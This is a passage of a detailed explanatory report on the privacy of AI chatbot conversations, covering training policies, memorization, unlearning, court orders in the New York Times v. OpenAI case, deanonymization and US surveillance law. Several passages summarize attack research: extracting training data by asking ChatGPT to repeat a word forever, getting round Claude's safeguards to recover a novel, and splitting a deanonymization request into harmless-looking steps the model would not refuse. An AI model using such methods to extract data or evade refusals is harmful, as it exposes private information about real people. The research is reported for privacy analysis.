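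They concluded that all six companies train on users' chats by default. Five had documents that supported this fairly directly. Amazon's written policies did not mention training on chats, so the conclusion about Amazon depends on a notice in the chat window that the company might use users' interactions to improve its AI models.

Important rules were often missing from the main policy, and the researchers had to read six OpenAI documents to understand the rules for ChatGPT. Only Microsoft described removing names, phone numbers and similar details from chats before training. Four of the six companies appeared to train on teenagers' chats, although Google did so only if the teenager agreed. The researchers also cite Business Insider reporting in which Meta contractors said they routinely saw details that identified users. The reporters identified at least one person from the chats they were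 shown.

An audit of policies can show what companies reserve the right to do, but not what they actually do. King and colleagues sometimes go further and assume that a company follows a practice unless it rules that practice out. This is reasonable as a warning to users, but weaker as evidence about the companies, whose lawyers may well reserve rights that the engineers never use. The paper is also inconsistent about Google, listing a way to opt out of training in its table but not in its text.

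Google's current notice removes that doubt, since turning off Keep activity stops training on future chats unless the user sends feedback, but Google can still turn chats into anonymized data to improve its services. Of the other changes since May 2025, Anthropic's reversal came just in time for the researchers to include it, while Meta and OpenAI introduced advertising based on chats later. The researchers recommended that lawmakers require companies to ask before training on anyone's chats, which none of the five audited companies in the table does by default.

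### Business customers get better terms

Employers usually get by default the privacy protections that consumers have to request. OpenAI does not train on content from its business, education and health care workspaces, or from software that customers build on its models, unless the organization chooses to share it. These accounts have no ads. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* limits storage of most text sent through its programming interface to 30 days. Some customers have negotiated "zero data retention", under which Anthropic stores nothing after the model responds. King and colleagues call this a two-tiered system, though the better terms protect the organization rather than its employees.

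Even negotiated terms can change. Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has kept 30 days of prompts and answers from its most capable models, including for most customers with zero-retention agreements. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks can be detected only across many requests, such as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden question hoping one will work. By default, no employee can read the stored text. If software flags it, a small group of approved reviewers can read it, and a log they cannot alter records each access.

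Few consumers know of any such log for their own chats, though OpenAI also logs its staff's access to conversations. Anthropic's reason for keeping the data is serious, but it applies to any capable model, and the company has said it may add future models to the list.

Software can also collect more data than customers could discover by reading the contract. In July 2026 a security researcher reported that Grok Build, a coding tool from the company then called SpaceXAI, was uploading far more of customers' code than its tasks required, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). The uploads seemed to stop soon after the researcher published, although users had not installed an update. SpaceXAI said it never kept code from customers with zero-retention agreements, and it promised to delete everything other users had uploaded.

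### How a model can repeat what it was trained on

Models trained on people's words learn general patterns, but they also memorize some passages, which a stranger may then be able to extract. Many people would accept training if a model learned only the patterns.

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues set out a standard test in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022). Researchers give the model the first part of a passage from its training data and have it choose the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word) at every step. If the model reproduces the rest exactly, the passage counts as extractable. Carlini and colleagues found that memorization increased with model size, prompt length, and the number of times a passage appeared in the training data.

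Assistants usually pick among several probable tokens with some randomness, so researchers now also calculate the odds of extraction. The chance that a model produces a whole passage is the product of the chances of each token. If the passage has 50 tokens and the model gives the right one a probability of 0.9 each time, the chance of getting all 50 is:

0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005, or half a percent.

That looks safe until somebody tries repeatedly. The chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is:

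1 − (1 − 0.005)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99.

In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues extracted training data from ChatGPT, a commercial assistant. They asked it to repeat a single word, such as "poem", forever. It eventually stopped repeating the word and produced other text, some of which matched documents on the web. For about $200, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages of training data, including real people's contact details. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT not to behave this way, and earlier tests had made it look much safer than it was.

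In January 2026 Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues reported similar tests with books. They recovered almost 96 percent of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after getting around its safeguards, and about 77 percent from Gemini 2.5 Pro without needing to get around any. They recovered only 4 percent from GPT-4.1.

A famous novel is especially easy for a model to memorize because copies and quotations of it are all over the internet. The woman's sentence about her drinking, in the earlier example, would appear only once, so a model is much less likely to reproduce it. There is still some risk, since Carlini and colleagues extracted names and phone numbers that appeared in only one document in a 2021 study of an older model, GPT-2. Nobody outside a provider can properly measure the risk for private chats, because the test requires a copy of the training data. The published studies use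 web pages and books because outsiders can check them.

Providers can reduce memorization by removing duplicates and names from the data before training. During training, they can use differential privacy, which limits how much any one example can change the model and adds random noise to mask the remaining effect. Google released a small model trained this way, VaultGemma, in 2025 and detected no memorization in it, but its abilities were roughly those of models from five years earlier.

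The third stage is the answer itself. A provider can train the model to refuse requests for personal data, as Anthropic does, or block any output that exactly matches a training passage. Daphne Ippolito and colleagues showed in 2022 that blocking exact matches gives little protection, because a model that could not repeat a passage word for word would often produce it with changed capitals or spacing. Such a filter would also miss a paraphrase, which could reveal to a stranger that a particular woman has started drinking again just as her own words would.

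### Why deletion does not reach a trained model

When a user deletes a chat, the provider can find the stored text and erase it. A model has no such entry to erase. It consists of billions of numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them a little after each batch of examples:

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient.

The gradient is a list showing how each weight affects the model's error on that batch. It depends on the current weights, so once a chat has changed them, every later adjustment is calculated from slightly different weights. Subtracting the chat's own adjustment would not remove those later effects. The only certain way to remove them is to return to a version of the model saved before it was trained on the chat and repeat the rest of the training without it, which no provider would do for one user.

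Anthropic discloses that if a user deletes a chat or turns off the training setting, it leaves her chats out of future training, but they stay in finished models and in any training already under way. To keep a conversation out of a model, she therefore has to act before training begins, and she has no way of knowing when that is.

Researchers have developed methods, known as unlearning, that need less computation than retraining and try to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain data, but the results have been fragile. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested several methods in 2024 and found that models kept about 21 percent of the knowledge that was supposed to be removed. When the researchers compressed the models, a routine step that makes them cheaper to run, the figure rose to 83 percent, because the methods had mostly hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

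American regulators have sometimes required companies to delete models as well as data. King and colleagues count three companies that the Federal Trade Commission had ordered to do so, none of which developed large language models. Such an order against a general-purpose assistant would destroy a product that hundreds of millions of people use, so the agency would presumably need a very strong case.

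### Two lawsuits about who else sees the conversation

In September 2026 two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action against OpenAI on behalf of everyone in their position. According to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, they allege that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, and that OpenAI misled users about how private the conversations were. No court has ruled on these claims.

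OpenAI concedes part of this on its help page about consumer data, which is not a reply to the complaint. According to the page, outside firms may see selected portions of users' content for safety and for data annotation, which means labeling or rating text so that a model can learn from it. OpenAI adds that access is limited to people who need it, that these firms owe it confidentiality, and that users can opt out of review for model improvement. The dispute is therefore likely to be mainly about how many conversations outsiders read and whether a help page is enough to tell people. A court may ask what a reasonable person would have understood from the terms.

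Another ChatGPT user has sued OpenAI in federal court in San Diego, claiming that it wrongly disclosed her queries to Meta and Google. In August 2026 OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reported OpenAI's argument that her claims fail "because she consented to OpenAI's terms of use and privacy policy", which tell users that the company may disclose their prompts to third parties.

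That argument fits poorly with OpenAI's assurance, on the same help page, that it does not share chat content for marketing or advertising purposes. Both statements can be true, since OpenAI might send prompts to a hosting company but never to an advertiser. Its US policy separately allows it to share "limited information" with marketing partners, some of whom collect it through cookies. But a user who had read both statements would reasonably conclude that her questions would not reach Meta. If general language about third parties amounts to consent, that consent covers almost any recipient.

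### Health modes and HIPAA

Providers have given some medical conversations better protection. In January 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, a separate space in ChatGPT where users can connect their medical records and data from apps such as Apple Health. At launch, OpenAI said it would store these conversations apart from other chats, with their own memory and extra encryption, and would not use them to train its main models. The same month, Anthropic began letting paying users in the United States connect their health records to Claude. Microsoft later added a similar space, Copilot Health.

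HIPAA does not usually apply to these consumer modes, because a company that offers an assistant directly to the public is not a health care provider, an insurer or a contractor of either. If a patient asks her doctor's office to send her file to ChatGPT Health, HIPAA covers the doctor's copy but not the identical copy that OpenAI receives.

HIPAA can apply when a hospital buys the assistant. OpenAI also sells ChatGPT for Healthcare, and if it handles patients' records for a hospital under the contract that HIPAA requires, it becomes the hospital's contractor and HIPAA binds it directly. If a nurse using the hospital's account and a patient using a personal one asked the same model about the same test result, only the nurse's conversation would come under HIPAA.

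Other laws fill part of the gap. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that break their promises about health data, as it did against BetterHelp. A separate FTC rule requires many health apps to report breaches, including disclosures that users did not authorize. Washington State's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, requires companies to get consent before collecting more health data than their service needs, and lets consumers sue.

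A separate mode also protects only what people put in it. The woman who wrote about her drinking in an ordinary chat may not have thought she was asking a medical question.

### What European law adds

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, applies regardless of what kind of company holds the data. Britain has kept its own version. Under both, a company must have a legal basis for each use of personal data, and it may not use the data for a purpose incompatible with the one it was collected for. Training a future model is a different purpose from answering a question.

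For training, OpenAI and Google both rely on "legitimate interests", a basis that does not require the user's consent. However, the company's interest must outweigh the user's rights, and the user can object. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) requires the company to ask for consent for personalized ads. People who refuse see generic ads based on details such as the current chat, their location and the time of day, or use a limited free plan without ads. The European policy also omits the American policy's clause on sharing information with marketing partners.

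Sensitive data poses the hardest problem for training. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits using data about health, sex life, religion, political opinions and several other subjects unless an exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent but not legitimate interests. A user who asks about her own drinking has arguably consented to an answer, but it is difficult to see how she has explicitly consented to training.

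In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, the prohibition on processing sensitive data covers the whole set. Chat logs contain both kinds of data. A provider could try to filter out the sensitive parts, but the WildChat study found that standard software misses much of what people would consider private.

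Courts have not applied this as strictly as the wording suggests. In May 2025 a court in Cologne, ruling in urgent proceedings, refused to stop Meta from training on the public posts of adult users in Germany. Public posts are a much easier case than private conversations, since their authors had already let anyone read them.

The GDPR also gives people a right to have their data erased, with exceptions for purposes such as legal claims. For stored chats, this works much like pressing delete, except that a user can complain to a regulator if the company refuses. California gives its residents some similar rights. People use tools for exercising such rights when they are easy to find. For example, SpaceXSI counted 229,589 downloads of Grok account data in 2025.

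It is harder to tell whether data protection law applies to a trained model. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant. It rejected the argument that a model is anonymous simply because it contains only numbers. The results of extraction tests like those on the Harry Potter novel could therefore determine whether the law applies to a model. The board added that a regulator may in some cases order a company to erase a model it trained unlawfully.

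No regulator appears to have gone that far with a major assistant. If ChatGPT produces false information about someone in Europe, that person can ask OpenAI to correct or remove it, and OpenAI promises to consider the request based on the law and "the technical capabilities of our models". The GDPR does not list technical difficulty among its exceptions to the right of erasure.

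## The court order to keep deleted ChatGPT conversations, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI normally erases a deleted ChatGPT conversation within 30 days. From May to September 2025, a federal court in New York required it to keep deleted conversations from almost every consumer account.

The New York Times had sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft on December 27, 2023, over the use of millions of its articles to build ChatGPT. Other news organizations and book authors brought similar suits, and the same Manhattan court now handles them together. Most of the dispute does not concern users, but the newspapers also allege that ChatGPT sometimes reproduces their articles for people who might otherwise have paid for them. Users' conversations are the best evidence of what ChatGPT gave them.

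### Why the judge stopped the deletions

A defendant must keep evidence that may matter to a lawsuit, even material it would normally throw away. Failure to do so is called spoliation, and a judge can punish it. According to the Southern District of New York's *Order* (2025) of May 16, the newspapers alleged that OpenAI had been deleting a significant portion of conversations on its Free, Plus and Pro plans since the day the Times sued.

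Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who supervises discovery in the case, first heard this complaint in January 2025 and refused to make OpenAI keep everything. But she suggested that users who heard about the lawsuit might delete conversations to cover their tracks, according to Malwarebytes' *OpenAI forced to preserve ChatGPT chats*. She also asked whether OpenAI could set the deleted conversations aside or anonymize them. OpenAI resisted what it called a "carte blanche, preserve everything request" and cited privacy laws around the world that let people have their data deleted.

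By May the newspapers had submitted figures suggesting that many conversations had been deleted, and OpenAI still had not told the judge whether it would preserve any without an order. On May 13, Wang (2025), in *Order*, directed the company to preserve and segregate all the conversations it would otherwise delete, whether a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it. The order set no end date. OpenAI asked her to reconsider on May 15, and she refused the next day.

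The judge's worry about users covering their tracks would matter if people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls deleted more conversations than others did, because the surviving conversations would then understate how often it happened. That is possible, but she cited no evidence for it in the May 13 order. A better reason for the order was that OpenAI, a defendant, was destroying records that might count against it and had not answered a question she had asked four months earlier.

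### Who was covered, and for how long

Lightcap (2025) told users in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* that the order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, as well as most businesses that sent text to OpenAI's models through its programming interface. VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order* reports that the order also covered temporary chats, and that OpenAI's chief executive used the occasion to propose a legal privilege for AI conversations. ChatGPT's Enterprise and Edu plans were exempt, as were interface customers with zero data retention agreements, whose text OpenAI never stored.

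If the woman who told ChatGPT about her drinking had deleted the conversation that June, it would have disappeared from her screen but stayed on OpenAI's servers. An employee who typed the same sentence into a ChatGPT Enterprise account could have had it erased.

OpenAI argued that the order was far too broad and forced it to break its promises to users. It also warned that a growing store of deleted conversations would create new risks of a data breach. It kept the conversations separate from its other systems and let only a small legal and security team access them. It also appealed the order to Sidney Stein, the district judge above Wang.

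Two users tried to join the case to object to the order. Wang turned down the first, who had filed on behalf of his company, because a company needs a lawyer to appear in federal court. The second, Aidan Hunt, argued that the order was a nationwide "mass surveillance program". Wang denied his request in June 2025 and rejected that description, since a private company was keeping its own data for the limited purposes of a lawsuit. Hunt exaggerated, but he had a real grievance. Unlike a therapist's patient, who can usually send her own lawyer to fight a demand for her records, ChatGPT's users had to rely on OpenAI, whose interest in keeping evidence from the newspapers happened to coincide with theirs.

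OpenAI's duty to keep deleted conversations ended on September 26, 2025, after 136 days. Lightcap wrote in October that the company would keep storing a limited set of user data from April to September 2025 because the Times was still demanding it. The set presumably begins in April because conversations deleted that month were still within OpenAI's 30-day deletion period when the court issued the order. OpenAI no longer had to keep any conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

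### From 1.4 billion conversations to 20 million

A separate dispute concerned the conversations that OpenAI had kept in the ordinary way. Tens of billions of them were in compressed storage, and OpenAI (2025) told the court that it could not search their text without first decompressing them, so both sides accepted that they would have to use a sample. The newspapers proposed 1.4 billion conversations in May 2025 and later asked for 120 million. OpenAI offered 20 million. The Decoder reports that OpenAI relied on a computer scientist, Taylor Berg-Kirkpatrick, who considered that number statistically valid.

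Twenty million sounds excessive until one sees how rare the relevant conversations were likely to be. The newspapers had estimated that between 0.001 and 0.006 percent of conversations involved their articles. At the low end, the sample would contain:

20,000,000 × 0.00001 = 200 relevant conversations.

A sample of 20,000 would probably have contained none. With 200, chance would usually move the count by no more than about 28 either way, which is precise enough to estimate how often ChatGPT reproduces the news. It is less useful for tracking changes over time, which the Times also wanted to do, because 200 spread evenly over two years would be only about eight a month.

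The newspapers accepted a sample of 20 million conversations, and OpenAI began removing personal details from it. In October 2025 the two sides discovered that they disagreed about how much of the sample OpenAI would hand over. The newspapers expected to receive all of it. OpenAI proposed to search it for them and hand over only the conversations connected with their articles, which the newspapers estimated would number 1,200 at most.

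The newspapers objected that negotiating search terms would reveal their lawyers' work product (material prepared for the lawsuit). OpenAI called this unsubstantiated because the parties had already negotiated search terms for other evidence in the case. A more persuasive objection is that OpenAI would have been choosing the evidence against itself. A search for a headline or a newspaper's name also finds copied text more reliably than it finds close paraphrases.

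On November 7 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations. She later ordered the company to also give them to the authors suing it, according to another OpenAI filing (2025).

### The ruling of January 5, 2026

OpenAI asked Stein to overturn the orders. It relied mainly on a 2010 appeals court decision about Raj Rajaratnam, a hedge fund manager whose telephone the government had tapped. The Securities and Exchange Commission wanted thousands of the recordings for its own lawsuit against him, and the appeals court held that the agency had no right to the irrelevant ones. OpenAI also cited a 2021 case about the weight-loss app Noom, in which another Manhattan judge ordered a keyword search of customers' chats with an automated coach so that the plaintiffs would not see the rest.

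Stein upheld both of Wang's orders. Data Privacy and Security Insider summarizes his reasoning:

- A conversation that has nothing to do with the newspapers can still be relevant. OpenAI's main defense is fair use, which permits some copying without permission, and what people ordinarily do with ChatGPT may help to establish it.
- Three safeguards together protected users well enough. The parties had cut tens of billions of conversations to 20 million, OpenAI would de-identify them, and a protective order limited what the parties could do with them.
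- OpenAI had found no authority requiring a judge to choose the least burdensome form of discovery, or to explain why she had rejected a party's alternative.
- The Rajaratnam recordings were secret and possibly illegal. ChatGPT's users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily, and nobody disputed that OpenAI held them lawfully.

Users give their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily, which distinguishes these records from a wiretap but doesn't reduce the harm to a user whose conversation a stranger reads. Someone who writes to ChatGPT about her marriage has not chosen to tell The New York Times's lawyers. Patients also speak voluntarily to their therapists, and they still expect confidentiality.

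As a district judge, Stein could set aside Magistrate Judge Wang's rulings only if they were clearly wrong or contrary to law, and he found that they were neither, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Under that standard, another judge could order a keyword search in a similar case and also be upheld.

### More conversations, and an accusation

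OpenAI complied. Its timeline of the case, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, describes access controls meant to stop the Times from copying or printing data that isn't directly relevant.

By the day after Stein's ruling, the newspapers were also seeking sanctions, millions of deleted ChatGPT conversations and logs from Microsoft's Copilot (Belanger, *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*, 2026). In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations, more than four times the original sample of 20 million. They date from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reciting protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Wang told the parties to agree on a way to de-identify them, following her rulings on the original sample. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's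 *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026) quotes her finding that a witness OpenAI had put forward to testify on its behalf was not properly prepared.

On July 9 the newspapers filed a motion for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of deleting conversations and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search for their articles. The News Plaintiffs (2026) also allege that OpenAI already held stores of de-identified, searchable conversations, and that it forced the court to accept the sample of 20 million by misdescribing these stores. OpenAI rejects the accusations and says it was protecting its users, according to 24matins' *La guerre du copyright entre la presse américain et OpenAI* (2026).

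If the newspapers are right, OpenAI used its users' privacy as a pretext for withholding evidence. Users would also have reason to be unhappy, because de-identified copies of their conversations remain after they delete the originals.

No ruling on the motion appears to have followed. Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that in early November 2026 both sides were still waiting for Stein to decide whether the copyright claims could be resolved without a trial.

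### Does removing names protect anyone?

TechRepublic's *OpenAI and NYT Clash Over Millions of Private ChatGPT Conversations* (2025) quotes a Times spokesperson as saying that "no ChatGPT user's privacy is at risk", because the court had ordered anonymized samples under a protective order. Times reporters had previously shown that anonymization can offer little protection.

In August 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million search queries from some 650,000 people, for researchers to use. It had replaced each person's name with a number. Two Times reporters read the searches of user 4417749, who had looked for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, and for several people with the surname Arnold. They traced the searches to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow, who confirmed that they were hers. AOL withdrew the data, but others had already copied it.

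Much of the harm came from the number, which linked months of searches into a description of one person. A single search for a landscaper identifies nobody. The reporters also had to identify the person by hand, and for years the effort this took protected most people whose names a company had removed.

Language models have made identifying people from anonymized posts cheap. For *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues collected the posts of 338 people on Hacker News, a technology forum, and removed names, links and account handles. They turned each person's posts into a profile of interests, career and location, then had a model with web access try to identify the person. It correctly named 226 of them, or 67 percent, and about nine in ten of the names it offered were right. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

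These people were easier to find than most because they weren't hiding. The researchers chose users who had linked their forum accounts to their LinkedIn pages, so that they could check the system's answers. On a much harder task, matching the same person's posts in different film forums on Reddit, the system found only 2.8 percent of the matches when 99 percent of its answers had to be correct. The older method they compared it with found none.

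Lermen and colleagues ran another test that is closer to the ChatGPT case. Anthropic had published interviews that an AI conducted with 125 scientists about their work, after redacting parts to protect the scientists' privacy. Li, another researcher, ran an attack on 24 of the transcripts and identified six people, partly by splitting the task into harmless-looking steps that the model would not refuse. Lermen and colleagues tried 33 transcripts without splitting the task this way. Their system proposed 11 names, and they judged nine to be correct, though they had no confirmed identities to check against. For the other 22 transcripts, the system refused or gave no name, so some of the protection came from the model's safeguards rather than the redaction.

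Scientists are also unusually exposed, because they describe projects they have published under their own names. A conversation about drinking contains much less to search for, but ordinary text can still reveal a lot to someone who already knows a little. In 2025 Rui Xin and colleagues tested a commercial Microsoft tool that strips identifying details, and found that it failed to protect 74 percent of the information in a set of medical case descriptions from an attacker who started with a few facts. The woman's husband would be such an attacker, and would only need to recognize her story.

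None of these experiments used the court's sample, which differs from their material in ways that mostly protect users. The sample isn't public, and one conversation usually contains less than a person's whole posting history, unless a reader can link several conversations in the sample to the same user. At the prices Lermen and colleagues paid, trying to identify the user behind each conversation would cost $20 million to $80 million, although someone could spend less by picking out the promising ones first. However, the WildChat conversations contained many sensitive details that standard software misses.

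The protective order and the access controls probably protect users more than the removal of names does. A newspaper's lawyer who tried to identify a ChatGPT user would risk punishment under the order, which would not bind a thief who stole the files. Even with these safeguards, other people can still read users' conversations. OpenAI cited a 2006 decision on a government demand for Google search data, in which a California judge refused to accept that removing identifying information eliminates all privacy issues.

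### Deletion, non-collection and the need for evidence

The preservation order overrode OpenAI's promise to delete conversations, but it did not affect zero-retention customers because OpenAI had no records of their conversations to preserve. Libraries apply the same principle when they delete the link between reader and book as soon as the book is returned, before anyone asks for the record. OpenAI, by contrast, keeps conversations indefinitely unless users ask it to delete them, and these users were asking after the lawsuit had begun. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, criticized OpenAI by arguing that a company that really cared about privacy would not collect so much data in the first place.

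Exceptions to zero retention, such as Anthropic's for its most capable models, weaken this protection because a court could presumably order the company to keep the stored text longer.

The newspapers reply that people who sue a company need evidence of what its product did, and OpenAI's own arguments strengthen their case. When the Times produced examples of ChatGPT reciting its articles, OpenAI answered that the newspaper had manipulated its prompts to get them and that people don't use ChatGPT that way. Only real users' conversations can show whether people use it that way. A provider that kept no conversations would be safe from such a test, and from anyone trying to prove that its assistant had given dangerous advice to thousands of people.

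This reply justifies a sample much better than it justifies the May 2025 order. The 20 million conversations came from those that OpenAI had retained anyway. In January 2026, OpenAI still held the deleted conversations, the ones users had the most reason to think were gone, in its locked store, and the newspapers were still asking for them. Wang could have ordered OpenAI to set aside a random, de-identified fraction of each day's deletions, which would have shown whether deleted conversations differed from the rest. Her question in January 2025 suggested a similar approach, and OpenAI might have avoided the broader order by answering it.

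## Warrants and subpoenas for records held by companies, 1976 to 2026

The newspapers that sued OpenAI wanted a sample of all users' conversations, but police officers and divorce lawyers usually want one person's and have no dispute with the company that stores them. The legal process they need depends on the Fourth Amendment, which restrains only the government, and the Stored Communications Act, which limits what some online companies may disclose to anyone. Lawyers disagree about how far either law protects conversations with an AI assistant.

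### Checks and telephone numbers

In the early 1970s, federal agents suspected Mitch Miller of running an illegal whiskey distillery in Georgia. Two banks answered subpoenas for his checks, deposit slips and statements without telling him. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not protect these records. The Court reasoned that Miller had given the information to the banks voluntarily and that their employees saw it in the course of their work. He therefore took the risk that they would pass it on, even though he had expected the banks to use it only for his banking.

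*Smith v. Maryland* (1979) applied the same reasoning to telephones. After a woman in Baltimore was robbed, she began to get threatening calls. The police had no warrant, but the telephone company agreed to their request to record the numbers dialed from Michael Smith's home, and hers was among them. The Court reasoned that callers know they are giving those numbers to the company. It also noted that the device recorded no conversation.

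Under the resulting rule, which lawyers call the third-party doctrine, people may lose constitutional protection for information they give to a company. The rule plainly puts at risk the protection of a ChatGPT user's non-content data, such as her payment details, which resemble Miller's deposit slips, and her login times, which resemble the numbers Smith dialed. It is harder to say whether the rule covers her messages. A broad reading of *Miller* would cover them, because she sends them to OpenAI and its reviewers may read them. But the Court had held in 1967 that police need a warrant to listen in on a telephone call, even though every call passes through a company's equipment.

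Congress can pass statutes to protect records that the Constitution does not protect. In 1978, it responded to *Miller* with a statute that generally requires federal agencies to notify bank customers when seeking their records and give them a chance to object. No comparable statute mentions AI conversations.

### Emails, cell towers and Google's location records

Steven Warshak sold herbal supplements in Ohio. Prosecutors investigating him for fraud obtained about 27,000 of his emails from his internet provider, using a subpoena and a court order that did not require probable cause. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the Sixth Circuit held that they should have had a warrant. The judges reasoned that email serves the same purpose as letters and telephone calls, and that the police may not open a letter just because the post office carries it. They still let the evidence stand because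 the agents had relied on the Stored Communications Act in good faith.

The *Warshak* opinion helps ChatGPT users less than it helps people who send email. The judges distinguished *Miller* partly because Warshak's internet provider only carried his messages, whereas Miller's banks were the intended recipients of what he gave them. OpenAI is likewise the recipient of a user's prompts. The judges also warned that a provider's stated intention to "audit, inspect, and monitor" emails might make an expectation of privacy unreasonable, and AI providers tell users that software checks their conversations and that staff read some of them. But the judges thought that a provider's mere ability to read messages was not enough to defeat that expectation, just as hotel guests keep their privacy even though the maid has a key.

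The Supreme Court first limited the third-party doctrine for digital records in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating a string of robberies had used a court order short of a warrant to obtain 127 days of records showing which cell towers Timothy Carpenter's phone had used, almost 13,000 locations. By five votes to four, the Court required a warrant. Chief Justice John Roberts stressed that the records revealed a great deal and that a phone produces them without any decision by its owner. He called the ruling narrow. Justice Anthony Kennedy dissented, but he allowed that the doctrine might not apply to the modern equivalents of a person's own papers, even if a company holds them, a category that fits chat histories better than cell-tower records.

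*Chatrie v. United States* began with the 2019 robbery of a credit union near Richmond, Virginia. A camera showed the robber holding a phone, but the police had no suspect. They got a geofence warrant, which requires a company to identify the phones in a given area at a given time. Google first produced data without names for 19 people who had been within 150 meters of the robbery during a one-hour period. The police asked for more data on nine of them, and then for the names of three, including Okello Chatrie. A federal appeals panel ruled in 2024 that none of this was a search, because Chatrie had chosen to turn on Google's Location History feature and the police had seen only about two hours of his movements.

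On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court again narrowed the third-party doctrine, this time for location data held by Google. The decision should help people who use AI assistants, because Google's users chose to turn on Location History, just as people choose to use ChatGPT. Prosecutors will find it harder to argue that choosing to use a service ends all protection for the records it stores.

*Chatrie* concerned records of where people had been, and courts may treat records of what people wrote differently. Riana Pfefferkorn, in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, published before the ruling, doubted that any outcome would settle the matter for AI companies, because many lower courts had read *Carpenter* narrowly in cases about other kinds of surveillance, and whichever side disliked the result in *Chatrie* would have a reason to draw fine distinctions.

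State courts disagree about whether people have a right to privacy in their Google searches, the older records most similar to AI prompts. In 2023 the Colorado Supreme Court held that the state's constitution protects a person's search history, but it let prosecutors use the evidence because the police had acted in good faith. In 2025 the lead opinion in a Pennsylvania Supreme Court case, *Commonwealth v. Kurtz*, concluded that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in ordinary searches.

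The content of a chat should surely get at least as much protection as an hour of someone's movements. A log of one phone near a credit union reveals much less than a woman's account to a chatbot of her drinking and her marriage. However, a serious counterargument is that she addressed her words to OpenAI itself, and the Supreme Court has not answered it.

### The Stored Communications Act, step by step

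Congress passed the Stored Communications Act partly because *Miller* had left computer records exposed. The Act covers electronic communication services, such as Gmail, which let users send or receive messages, and remote computing services, such as Dropbox, which offer storage or computer processing to the public. One company can provide both. The Act does not cover an airline merely because it sells tickets through its website.

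The Act bars a covered company that serves the public from knowingly disclosing the content of its users' communications unless an exception applies. The exceptions include the user's consent, disclosures needed to run the service, and reports of child sexual abuse material to the national clearinghouse. Content includes any information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication, so it covers summaries as well as the text itself.

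Police can compel disclosure, and what they need depends on what they want.

| What the police want | What they need | An example from a ChatGPT account |
|---|---|---|
| Basic subscriber data | A subpoena | Name, login times, internet address, card number |
| Other non-content records | A court order, based on specific facts showing that the records are relevant and material to an investigation | Logs of which features the user opened |
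| Content | A warrant | The sentence about drinking, and ChatGPT's reply |

The last row reflects later practice more than the original statute. In 1986 Congress let the police obtain messages more than 180 days old with a subpoena or a court order if they notified the user. The Sixth Circuit found this unconstitutional for email in *Warshak*, and large providers then began requiring a warrant for content of any age.

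The Act's emergency exception lets a provider disclose either kind of data without any of these if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay.

Private litigants have less access than the police, because the Act has no exception for civil subpoenas. In 2008, a federal court in Virginia refused to let the insurer State Farm obtain two witnesses' emails from AOL. If ChatGPT comes under the Act, the husband's lawyer in a custody case cannot get the woman's conversations from OpenAI. He can still demand them from her, and a judge can order her to produce them.

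The Act also has large gaps. A provider may give non-content data to anyone except a government, so the Act would not stop it from selling a list of its customers. A user whose provider breaks the rules can sue for at least $1,000, but a defendant cannot get evidence excluded just because the police violated the Act to obtain it. The police can also ask a judge to forbid the provider from telling the user about a demand.

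### Does it cover an AI assistant?

Congress did not have conversational AI in mind when it passed the Act in 1986. In a paper for Lawfare, Rick Salgado and Stephanie Pell nonetheless argue from the Act's legislative history that a prompt to an AI service is the content of an electronic communication, even if no second person receives it. They also argue that AI companies are at least remote computing services.

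Pfefferkorn agrees and adds a comparison with ordinary websites. Courts have treated the exchange of information between a browser and a website as an electronic communication for more than 20 years, and they have accepted that search queries and text typed into online forms can be content. A prompt looks much like these, and the assistant's answer also carries the substance of the exchange.

This establishes that a prompt is a communication, but the company receiving it must also be an electronic communication service or a remote computing service. Older cases about websites make it uncertain whether OpenAI is either one, because a ChatGPT user writes to OpenAI much as a shopper writes to Amazon. A federal judge in California held in 2001 that Amazon was not an electronic communication service merely because customers sent it messages. A federal judge in New York reached the same conclusion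 about the airline JetBlue in 2005, and also found that it was not a remote computing service.

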